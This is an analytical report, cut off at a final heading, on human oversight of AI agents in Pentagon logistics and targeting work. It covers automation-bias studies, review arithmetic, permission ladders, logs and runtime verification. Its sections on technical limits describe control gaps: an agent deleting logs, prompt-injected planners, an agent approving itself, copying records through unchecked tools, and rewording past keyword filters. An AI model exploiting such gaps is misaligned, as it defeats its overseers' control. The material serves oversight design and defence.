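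The largest experiment with a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), recruited 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practiced for five rounds with feedback, then completed ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

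After participants gave their first answer, a supposed team member usually offered a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had had extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time overall.

How often people changed their answer on AI advice depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

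These percentages measure how often people switched, and switching is sometimes correct. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people resisted more bad advice or that they ignored more good advice. The 16% is also uncertain because few participants scored near the top of the scale, and three-quarters scored below about a third of the maximum.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that distinguishes good switches from bad ones. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The paper compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

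The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8% of the time and civilians 18%, even though the task was simple and the answer was visible.

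The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may be too high. Each participant had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which would give about 1,560 civilian trials and 524 cadet trials. The study's totals are close to these, at 1,592 and 516, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The 45% may therefore count people who kept a right answer as rejecting advice.

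How thoroughly an adviser had been tested influenced the cadets more than the civilians. Across AI and human advisers, the cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. For the civilians, the two rates were almost the same. This is encouraging because it suggests that officers would adjust their reliance on an agent if they had honest test results for it.

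It is unclear how much of the difference comes from military education. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. They were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time far more people had used AI. They were also students rather than serving officers or intelligence analysts.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. This is a serious gap for staff work, where the danger may be something the agent never mentions, like the sixth part in the truck example.

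Professionals at their own jobs may do better than people in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on software that explains its output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were paid online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show bias, the evidence was much weaker. (The review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate.)

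The review's explanation is that online workers have little reason to check carefully and are better off finishing quickly. An experienced clerk with 150 drafts to approve before going home is in much the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

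### Do people notice an agent's mistakes?

Judging one aircraft is much easier than checking the whole sequence of steps an agent took. In two 2026 studies, people oversaw agents that worked in several steps. Neither was a study of soldiers or intelligence analysts, but both are closer to the supply officer's job than the aircraft task is.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. In the first, people checked the agent's work using the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between. They missed small errors that had large effects. After trying three alternative designs, the researchers built a new interface that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

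A display of the agent's assumptions could show the supply officer that the truck agent had counted one part as on its way, but somebody would still have to doubt that assumption and look up the order. Faster checking is a real benefit, but an office that then gave each reviewer more drafts would lose the time saved. The reviewers' added confidence might make the larger workload look safe.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) helps explain why diligent people miss errors. Its 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work contained silent defects, which raise no error message. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they did produce. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially.

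The study distinguishes how much oversight people think they exercise, how much they visibly exercise, and how much of it is effective. A headquarters can easily record the first by asking its staff and the second by counting clicks and minutes. The supply officer could score well on both after spending half an hour checking five correct orders and still know nothing about the sixth part.

### How many users have had training?

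In March 2026, Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* reported that 1.2 million Defense Department employees had used Google's chatbot on GenAI.mil since December, but that only 26,000 people had completed AI training in that time, or about one for every 46 users. Future sessions were fully booked.

Engadget was relaying a Bloomberg story. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) confirms the date and the announcement, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks. The training figure appears to rest on the one Bloomberg report. It is plausible for March but must now be out of date, since more people will have taken the booked sessions.

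The number of users has also grown. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said in a September speech that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the figure in its title within two days of that speech. The portal can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history, so one figure is wrong or the officials were counting different things. Harper gives no newer training figure. At the pace of the first three months, training half a million heavy users would take nearly five years.

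It is also unclear what the 26,000 learned. A course on writing good prompts would do little to help someone notice a missing part. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, the Marine Corps' AI lead, Maj. Christopher Clark, calls training "really the key." But he was talking mainly about getting hesitant Marines to use the portal, and training could do that without making them any better at catching errors.

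A short course on AI might make people trust it more. In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on its advice most often, and a brief introduction could move a beginner into that group. This is only a possibility, because the experiment compared different people rather than following anyone through a course. The West Point results suggest that longer education may do better.

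Supervisors would probably gain most from seeing test results for the agent they use, including the errors it tends to make. Richard and colleagues note that people can adjust how much they rely on a system only if its level of performance has been defined. Most of the 100,000 agents that staff built with Agent Designer probably have no performance measurements.

### An example with 200 drafts a day

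Suppose an office's agents write 200 drafts a day, such as orders or reports, and 4% of them are wrong. A reviewer needs five minutes for each draft and catches 70% of the wrong ones. All of these numbers are invented, and none of the studies above supports a 70% catch rate for military staff.

The agents produce eight wrong drafts a day. Reviewing every draft takes about 17 hours, so the office needs at least two full-time reviewers. On average, they catch 5.6 wrong drafts and miss 2.4. Reviewing a random fifth, or 40 drafts, takes 3 hours 20 minutes. That sample contains 1.6 wrong drafts on average, and the reviewer catches 1.1 of them, so 6.9 wrong drafts go out each day.

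| What the office reviews | Hours a day | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A random fifth | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| A fifth chosen for risk, with half of the wrong drafts in it | 3.3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Everything | 16.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Everything, by two people in turn | 33.3 | 7.3 | 0.7 |

The last row assumes that the second reviewer catches 70% of the errors the first one missed. This is optimistic, because two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If neither would question an open order, a second review would not catch errors like the one with the sixth part.

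Reviewers also reject good drafts. If they send back 5% of the 192 correct ones, that is almost ten a day, more than the number of wrong drafts they catch. Most of their objections would then be mistaken, and the people who handle those objections might start to ignore them.

Full review may still be worth the time it takes. If writing a draft by hand takes 20 minutes, 200 drafts would take 67 hours, and the office saves 50 hours even after review. If a draft takes six minutes by hand, full review uses up five-sixths of the time saved. Checking every draft can therefore make sense for an office that writes long reports but not for one that fills in short forms.

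Some offices no longer have enough staff to review agents' work. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said after staff cuts that government does not "have the resources anymore" to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents work without human oversight only if they had minimal privileges and the agency monitored its networks continuously. At the same event, however, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people in the loop. Both work for civilian agencies, but the Pentagon has lost staff too.

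Better agents would make reviewing duller. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer sees a wrong one about every two hours of reading, and at 0.4%, every 21 hours. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But even if reviewers caught only 30% of wrong drafts instead of 70%, about 0.6 wrong drafts a day would go out, down from 2.4. A very good agent can therefore be safer than a mediocre one even when it is supervised less well, provided that its rarer errors are no more serious.

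Reviewing a random sample of drafts stops few errors, but it is a good way to measure how common they are. If the share of wrong drafts doubled to 8%, the reviewer of the random fifth would find about 11 in a five-day week instead of five or six. A reviewer who checks only drafts that look risky could miss such a change. An office can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing in a few drafts with known errors.

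### The argument that final approval is empty

All this arithmetic assumes that a reviewer could in principle tell a wrong draft from a right one. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this assumption fails for language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where lethal force is involved. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

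In one of her examples, a commander believes a hostage is on one of several trucks and tells an agent to find out which one. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, consistent with the hostage's clothing, and names the most probable truck. With older software, people had to decide beforehand what counted as important, such as an object crossing a perimeter. Here the agent decides which sensors to use, how to interpret conflicting readings, and when it has enough evidence to stop looking or to ask a person.

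Davidovic argues that three other features of agents take more decisions away from people. The agent interprets its instructions, including any about when to consult somebody. It divides the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. Its memory affects how it processes new information, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

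International negotiators want people to keep "context-appropriate" judgment and control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what this means. Davidovic proposes a minimum standard, which is that a person's judgment must be part of the explanation of why one target was hit and another wasn't. Since the choice and interpretation of data usually explain this, she concludes that when an agent chooses and interprets the data, the person who approves the strike has almost nothing to contribute.

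She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

People still set the agent's goals, but the order to find the hostage explains only why the agent searched the trucks, not why it picked the third one. People could also check a sample of the agent's work, as in the example of 200 drafts. Sampling shows how often the agent is wrong, which helps with safety, one of the purposes Davidovic lists for human judgment. It helps less with another, tracing responsibility for a particular strike, because the work behind that strike may not have been in the sample.

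The best reply is that people can check the sources. If an officer opens the footage from the three cameras and sees that the blue is a tarpaulin, human judgment has changed the outcome. But the officer would also need to see what the agent left out, such as footage from a fourth camera that shows the same blue on another truck. The prosecutor could have avoided her mistake by asking for the whole police file, had she had time and a reason to doubt the summary.

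Davidovic replies that nobody could follow so much processing in real time without another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data. People would then judge whether the agents were behaving normally rather than whether the target is the right one. This argument is convincing when options appear within seconds, as the Pentagon promises for Agent Network. It is less convincing for a planned strike on a fixed building, where staff may have days to recheck the original images. The time available seems to matter more than whether the software is an agent.

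Commanders have also always relied on information that other people selected. Davidovic's standard can allow for this because a human analyst's judgment would still be part of the explanation, whereas an agent removes that judgment. This is a strong point about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the agent will select worse evidence than a tired analyst. If the agent selects better evidence, a strike might be less likely to kill the wrong people, even if the commander's approval means less.

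She does not think a ban is realistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it can't work, and to limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome. She calls a final sign-off "little more than window-dressing" where agents have displaced that judgment.

### Does the argument hold for logistics?

Davidovic limits her conclusion to lethal uses, but her reasoning about selected information also applies to the truck agent. The officer saw only what the agent selected, so approving five correct drafts did nothing to catch the omission of the sixth part. In logistics too, approval can provide no check on what an agent leaves out.

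An officer can catch mistakes within an agent's drafts. An order for a brake part lists a quantity, a depot and a unit, and the officer can check all three in minutes. If the depot ships the wrong part because the officer didn't check, the officer's judgment is clearly part of the reason.

Supply work also makes it easier to look for omissions. The battalion has a list of its trucks, so the officer can pick three at random and work out from the original records what each will need, without using the agent's list. This check is better at finding widespread omissions than isolated ones. If the battalion has 60 trucks and the agent's omission affects 12 of them, the three trucks will include at least one of the 12 about half the time. If it affects only one truck, the chance is 5%.

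Some omissions become apparent without a check, because a truck that lacks a part eventually stops running. The officer then learns of the error and can search for others like it, whereas a commander who strikes the wrong building may never find out.

These advantages shrink as the stakes and the pace rise. An agent that divides scarce fuel among brigades in wartime helps decide which of them can fight, and it may draw on hundreds of reports, more than any one officer could read. A commander who has ten minutes to approve its plan is in nearly the same position as Davidovic's prosecutor, even though the agent never selects a target.

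## Which technical limits make an agent safer to use?

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from mistakes that a supply officer misses. If the truck-parts agent has no permission to release orders, its mistakes can't make a depot ship a part until somebody approves the order. Separate software has to enforce this limit, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," said Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security company that sells this kind of software, in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

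### Permissions ordered by consequence

An office can sort an agent's actions by how much harm a wrong one could do and how easily someone could repair it. From lowest to highest, the levels are reading, drafting something for approval, making a reversible change, and making a change that is hard to undo. The table sorts the 40 steps of the truck-parts task this way, with invented times.

| Level | Steps | Check | Time for the check |
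|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 1–12, 14–31, 38 | Software confirms that the agent may read the record | Under a second in total |
| Draft for approval | 33–37, 39 | Software compares each draft with the stock database and the order limits | A few seconds |
| Reversible change | 13, 32 | Software keeps the old version of the agent's notes and links each new line to a record | A few seconds |
| Hard to undo | 40 | The officer reads five orders, then software checks the stock again | 25 minutes, plus the wait for the officer |

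Saved notes rank above drafts because later steps use a note immediately, while a draft has no effect until the officer approves it. Step 39 counts as drafting because its message goes only to that officer. Sending the same message to a supplier would belong at the top level because nobody can unsend it.

The agent can wait longer for the officer to notice a request than for the officer to read it. If the officer takes ten minutes to notice each request, requiring approval for all 40 steps would delay the agent by nearly seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a single approval.

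This order ranks actions only by their direct harm. The truck agent's most damaging mistake was in a lookup at step 9, an action on the lowest level. An agent can also expose secrets just by reading, if it combines individually harmless records into a list of weak units, so access to several such sources deserves more caution than access to one.

The FedScoop commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes a similar ladder with three levels: advice, reversible actions and consequential actions. It also proposes that every agent a government agency buys come with a statement of what it can access, change and send without approval. If the Defense Logistics Agency published such statements for its nearly 200 bots, outsiders could tell how many can change records.

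### Government advice to start with low-risk tasks

The main official advice on these limits is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) released it on April 30 and encouraged defence organisations to adopt its measures. CISA (2026) announced it the next day.

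The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend that organisations start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expand step by step. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

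Drafting transfer orders for truck parts probably counts as low-risk in peacetime. In a war, the same task produces a list of vehicles that are about to break down, which is sensitive information. Finding targets isn't low-risk on any ordinary reading, yet eight weeks after this advice, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, launched Agent Network to find targets.

The guidance also tells organisations to consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. For the truck with the missing sixth part, a scripted bot could list every order open for more than a year, and it would have found the one from 2017 without a language model.

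### Narrow credentials and separate identities

In one scenario from the guidance, a purchasing agent has broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews this access only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent's access. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

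Narrow credentials limit the harm that can be done by an attacker or by an agent that exceeds its instructions. The truck agent needs to read one battalion's records and three depots' stock, and to create drafts. For step 40, the supply system could issue a credential that works only for the five approved orders and expires after ten minutes. ASD's ACSC recommends such credentials for high-impact actions, and a fresh permission check at every request, because earlier permission may no longer be valid.

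An agent with limited access to records can miss useful options. If a depot has the needed part but the agent can't read that depot's records, it will never recommend the depot.

Giving each agent a separate identity helps an office tell who did what. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent works through an employee's account, the log may show that the account opened a system but not whether the employee or the agent did it. MeriTalk reports that Rojas of the US Agriculture Department wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges or roles. A separate identity also lets an office shut off a misbehaving agent without locking a sergeant out of the supply system.

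An agent's identity should depend on more than its display name, which the agent that called itself "Alex Turner" could change. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and tying its permissions to them. An agent could then change its display name without gaining anyone else's access.

### Checks against records, and limits on orders

Just before step 40, software can look up each part again and confirm that the depot has enough unreserved stock and that the truck belongs to the battalion. This would catch a subagent's false report of twelve available filters, or a part number the agent copied wrongly.

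Such a check is only as accurate as the record it relies on. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to confirm critical facts against multiple sources, but this helps only if the sources don't copy the same figure. Richard and colleagues note a similar limit for software that checks messages between agents. It finds malformed or out-of-range content and misses content that has the right form but is wrong.

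Spending and quantity limits guard against large errors, including those an adversary causes through prompt injection. Suppose a battalion uses six oil filters a month and the monthly limit is ten. An order for 12 would fail, but four orders for ten would all pass if the software checked each one separately, so it has to add up the month's orders. The limit would also block a battalion that needs 40 filters before a long march, so someone on duty must be able to raise it quickly, and the agent must not be able to raise it itself.

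### Logs and rollback

A complete log lets an office catch false reports of finished work, such as a claim to have checked a depot that the agent never queried. This works only if the agent can't edit the log. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the evidence. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

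The six agencies warn that long reasoning chains make logs large and repetitive, which hides the useful entries. An office that ran the truck task 200 times a day would log 8,000 steps. A log also doesn't prevent anything unless a person or another program reads it in time.

Rollback returns records to an earlier state after an agent has corrupted them. Suppose an agent overwrites stock figures on Monday and the office notices on Wednesday. Restoring the whole database to its state on Monday morning would also erase the records of two days of deliveries. It is better to store the old value with each change the agent makes, so that staff can undo only those changes.

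Even then, other people and agents may have copied the wrong figures. Richard and colleagues point out that a correction has to reach every summary and shared note that relied on the error, and that damage accumulates until it does. A shipped part is harder still to correct because someone has to drive it back. An office can move step 40 down a level by holding each approved order for, say, two hours before it reaches the depot. This delays every order by two hours, which matters little with a 30-day horizon but a lot in a battle.

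### Staged release and retesting

In a staged release, an agent starts with few permissions and gains more as evidence builds up. This protects against failures that nobody thought to test for. Army Cyber Command is taking this approach with agents that work on the Army's networks. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* relays a DefenseScoop report that the agents first operated in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems, and later on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said the command treats each agent like a new human operator who is "only allowed to do so much", and that it wants to reduce the guardrails gradually.

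He also said that none of the agents had yet strayed. This is encouraging but weak evidence without knowing how many tasks the agents performed or how the command would detect one that had strayed. The Army still hasn't settled which actions agents may take in response to an attack. Eubank thought the question would be whether people are ready to let an agent act.

The truck agent could start by reading records while clerks did the same work without it, so the office could compare the two sets of results. It could then draft orders, and later release cheap parts on its own. Sixty runs without a failure, or twelve weeks of daily use, would rule out only failure rates above about 5%. The next stage should therefore be one where the office could accept a wrong result in one run out of 20.

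An agent's permissions should also shrink when the evidence supporting them expires, and stay reduced until the office has retested the agent. The evidence expires when the model, tools or instructions change, or on a set date. The set date covers changes that nobody announces, such as notes accumulating in the agent's memory.

Full retests after every small change would be expensive. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from medical device regulation, which lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for a limited range of modifications. Under such a plan, the truck agent might need only a short check before adding a depot that uses the same record format, while a new model would require the full test. They also suggest reopening approval when the agent's behaviour changes, an idea modelled on aviation and nuclear power. How large a change should trigger this is still unsolved.

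### Runtime constraints in simulated missions

A runtime constraint is a rule enforced by separate software that can block an agent's action before it takes effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests such rules on simulated medical evacuations and supply convoys. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software first applies it to a copy of its model of the situation. If the result breaks no rule, the software carries out the call. Otherwise it blocks the call and returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

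| What the rule concerns | Example from the evacuation scenario |
|---|---|
| Place | A casualty's record must not be able to reach a system outside the approved medical networks |
| Place | A landing zone must be a set distance from any threat, unless terrain shields it |
| Order and time | Sending a record to a partner requires earlier authority for that casualty and that partner |
| Order and time | A launch requires recent clearance and, for an urgent casualty, a report less than an hour old |
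| Text | A summary of a protected record must not go out if it still contains identifying details |
| All three | An aircraft with the protective medical marking must not cross the front line with non-medical cargo |

The last rule shows why the software has to keep a record of earlier steps. An agent might request the medical marking, plan a route across the front line, and add a line about ammunition to the free text of the cargo list. Each action is permitted on its own, but if the aircraft then crossed the line, the three together would amount to misuse of a protected emblem. A filter that examined only the current call would allow the crossing.

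For each of the two settings, Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine sequences of calls that led to a violation and nine harmless ones. Without rules, all nine violations happened. Rules about place alone, time alone or text alone each left seven violations, and the best pair left three. With all the rules on and suspected violations blocked too, none of the nine happened and the software refused none of the harmless sequences. A filter without memory missed six of the nine violations and refused three harmless sequences. The researchers acknowledge that testing their rules on violations designed against them will make the rules look better than they are.

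They then ran complete missions in which a planner chose a medical facility for an urgent casualty and sent the casualty's record there. In the largest test, the planner was an ordinary scripted program that contained none of the rules on releasing records. A much smaller test used the small language model Llama 3.2 3B as the planner.

| Planner | Hostile instruction in its input? | Runs per condition | Violations without enforcement | Violations with enforcement |
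|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | No | 400 | 77.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 12 | 6 runs | 0 runs |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 12 | 1 run | 0 runs |

The software blocked at least one action in 308 of the 400 scripted missions. Of those, 248 (80.5%) still ended with a permitted delivery, typically after two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. The planner ended the other 60 without a delivery, so the share of missions that delivered the record fell from 100% to 85%.

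The 80.5% success rate mainly reflects how often the researchers left no permitted facility within reach, not how well an agent copes with refusals. That was the situation in all 60 failures, so the planner recovered every time it could. The researchers had also programmed it to react correctly. It tried the next facility if the refusal concerned the place, and asked for approval if that was missing. A language model may misread the refusal, and a real commander may take an hour to answer a request for approval.

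The results with Llama address the question more directly but are much less certain. There were no violations in 12 runs, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 24%. The software also refused more calls in ordinary runs (4.6 on average) than in runs with a hostile instruction (2.4), so enforcement can slow down an agent that would not have broken a rule. Checking each call took about five millionths of a second, so any delay comes from the agent having to try again after a refusal.

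The most useful finding for a supply office may be how the researchers' own rules failed. The software blocked an agent from opening a channel that would expose a record to a forbidden system, but the agent could copy the record there because the copying tool and two others didn't go through the same check. The agent could also grant itself the authority that a rule required, which the researchers fixed by recording who issued each approval and ignoring those from the agent.

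The evaluators found these gaps only after finishing the rest of the evaluation, and they may not have found them all. The truck agent could have similar gaps. For example, a rule that blocks unapproved transfer orders won't work if the agent can place an emergency order through another screen or tick the officer's approval box itself.

### What the rules can't catch

Suppose a depot has two filters, but a clerk records 12. The agent orders five for the battalion, the quantity is under the limit, the officer approves, and the software confirms that the depot has enough. The order breaks no rule, but the battalion gets only two filters. The checker compares the agent's actions with a model of the world, and Kekatos and colleagues say that their assurance doesn't cover changes in the world that the software can't observe.

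Rules about text are also easy to evade. The software in the study searched for a fixed list of words, so an attacker could get past it by describing the ammunition with different words. A better classifier would miss fewer violations, but it would still sometimes miss one or flag acceptable text.

Omissions are harder to prevent with rules, which can block an action but can't make the agent do something it hasn't considered. The researchers note that their system can't express an obligation such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility. Their one-hour rule is an awkward substitute because, taken literally, it would stop a helicopter from leaving 61 minutes after the report, although a late flight is surely better than none.

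An office can sometimes use software to prevent an omission it foresees. For the sixth truck part, the software could hold back the summary in step 39 until the agent has investigated every open order more than a year old.

Finally, a permitted action can still be a bad decision. An agent might take the last brake part from a unit that is about to attack and give it to one in reserve, even though the quantities, approvals and credentials are all in order. Richard and colleagues recommend using rules only for the outer limits of what an agent may do. Within those limits, a person still has to judge whether the order makes sense, and detecting a false stock figure may require someone to count the stock in person.

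## What do the rules require, and who is responsible?

A supply office can give its truck-parts agent narrow credentials, order limits and a log the agent can't edit, but few published US rules clearly require this. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy applies to weapons. The Pentagon's general guidance on AI is broader but weaker, and its current strategy treats many approval steps as obstacles.

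### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It took effect in January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version.

The Pentagon directive's categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive also has a category for weapons that select their own targets while an operator supervises and can intervene. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. In 2016 US diplomats told the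 United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive doesn't require a person in the loop, although people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which describes the 2012 version, points out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. A proposed autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. Cyber weapons were exempt, and the 2023 version also excludes them. Army Cyber Command's agents could therefore fall outside the directive even if the Army lets them act against an attacker.

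The truck agent doesn't select or engage targets, so the directive doesn't cover it. This is sensible because a senior weapons review for every stock query would waste time. The gap matters more for agents that inform decisions to use force. For example, an agent might read intelligence reports and rank ten buildings as possible targets. A commander then picks the first, and a missile flies to that building's coordinates. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. The agent isn't part of the missile, so the directive might not cover its ranking, even if the ranking determined the commander's choice.

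Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions classify agents that propose courses of action, and suggests that autonomy may no longer lie mainly in the weapon. According to Stanley, some agents on GenAI.mil already give staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Wrong advice could contribute to an unlawful strike, but an agent that only gives advice is hard to describe as a weapon.

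In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest version known to the public.

The same memorandum revoked the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance based on it, and ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems. The new policy may not cover the truck agent either, because the legal definition of a national security system generally excludes routine business applications, including logistics, unless they are classified. An ordinary supply system would then come under the White House budget office's general rules for AI in government.

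### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The Pentagon issued its AI strategy on January 9, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's summary for contractors, lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader. One of them, Agent Network, is for battle management, and another, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial models. A third, Enterprise Agents, is to produce a playbook for designing and deploying agents quickly and securely in office work. The truck agent would belong under this third project.

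| Deadline | What the strategy orders |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Each major part of the department names at least three follow-on projects |
| 90 days | CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, sets benchmarks for models' "objectivity", for use in buying them |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services start to include "any lawful use" language |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Suppliers can deliver the model for use in the department |
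| 7 days after refusing a request for data | The office that refused justifies its decision |

An office that wants 299 runs without a failure has to start again with each new model, and the deadline for new models leaves little time to do so. Daily use would supply only about 20 runs in a month. The deadline is workable only for offices that already have a few hundred old cases with known answers, which would let them run the whole test in days.

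The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Its list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification and the formal authorisation to run software on a network. Most of the Pentagon's AI rules aren't statutes, so the board could in principle waive them. The board may mostly remove duplicated paperwork, but the strategy measures projects by how fast they deploy, which gives their leaders a reason to treat slow tests as barriers.

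Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended this approach in a January speech. He said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ. This could be true of a tool the United States needs before an adversary has it, but it is less convincing for truck parts in peacetime, when another month of testing would do the battalion little harm.

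### Oversight inside the Pentagon

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. They apply to AI in general, so they cover staff agents as well as weapons. But the document is a memo and "not a department instruction", Alissa Czyz told NPR. She led a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog.

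GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, reports that the Pentagon had 378 AI use cases in February. GAO examined ten, including some that used agentic AI. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. According to KJZZ, however, four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Because GAO selected only ten projects, the findings don't show how common these problems are across all 378 use cases. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying in the case of agents, because their behaviour can change after a test as their notes accumulate.

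CDAO is responsible for both spreading AI through the department and overseeing its responsible use. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised positions by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council meant to resolve problems across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

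CDAO officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was being restructured. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and write a charter, but had carried out neither by October 22. Three people would struggle to advise the people who built the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. Reviewing all the agents, which nobody has assigned them to do, would mean more than 33,000 each.

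### Enacted law and bills

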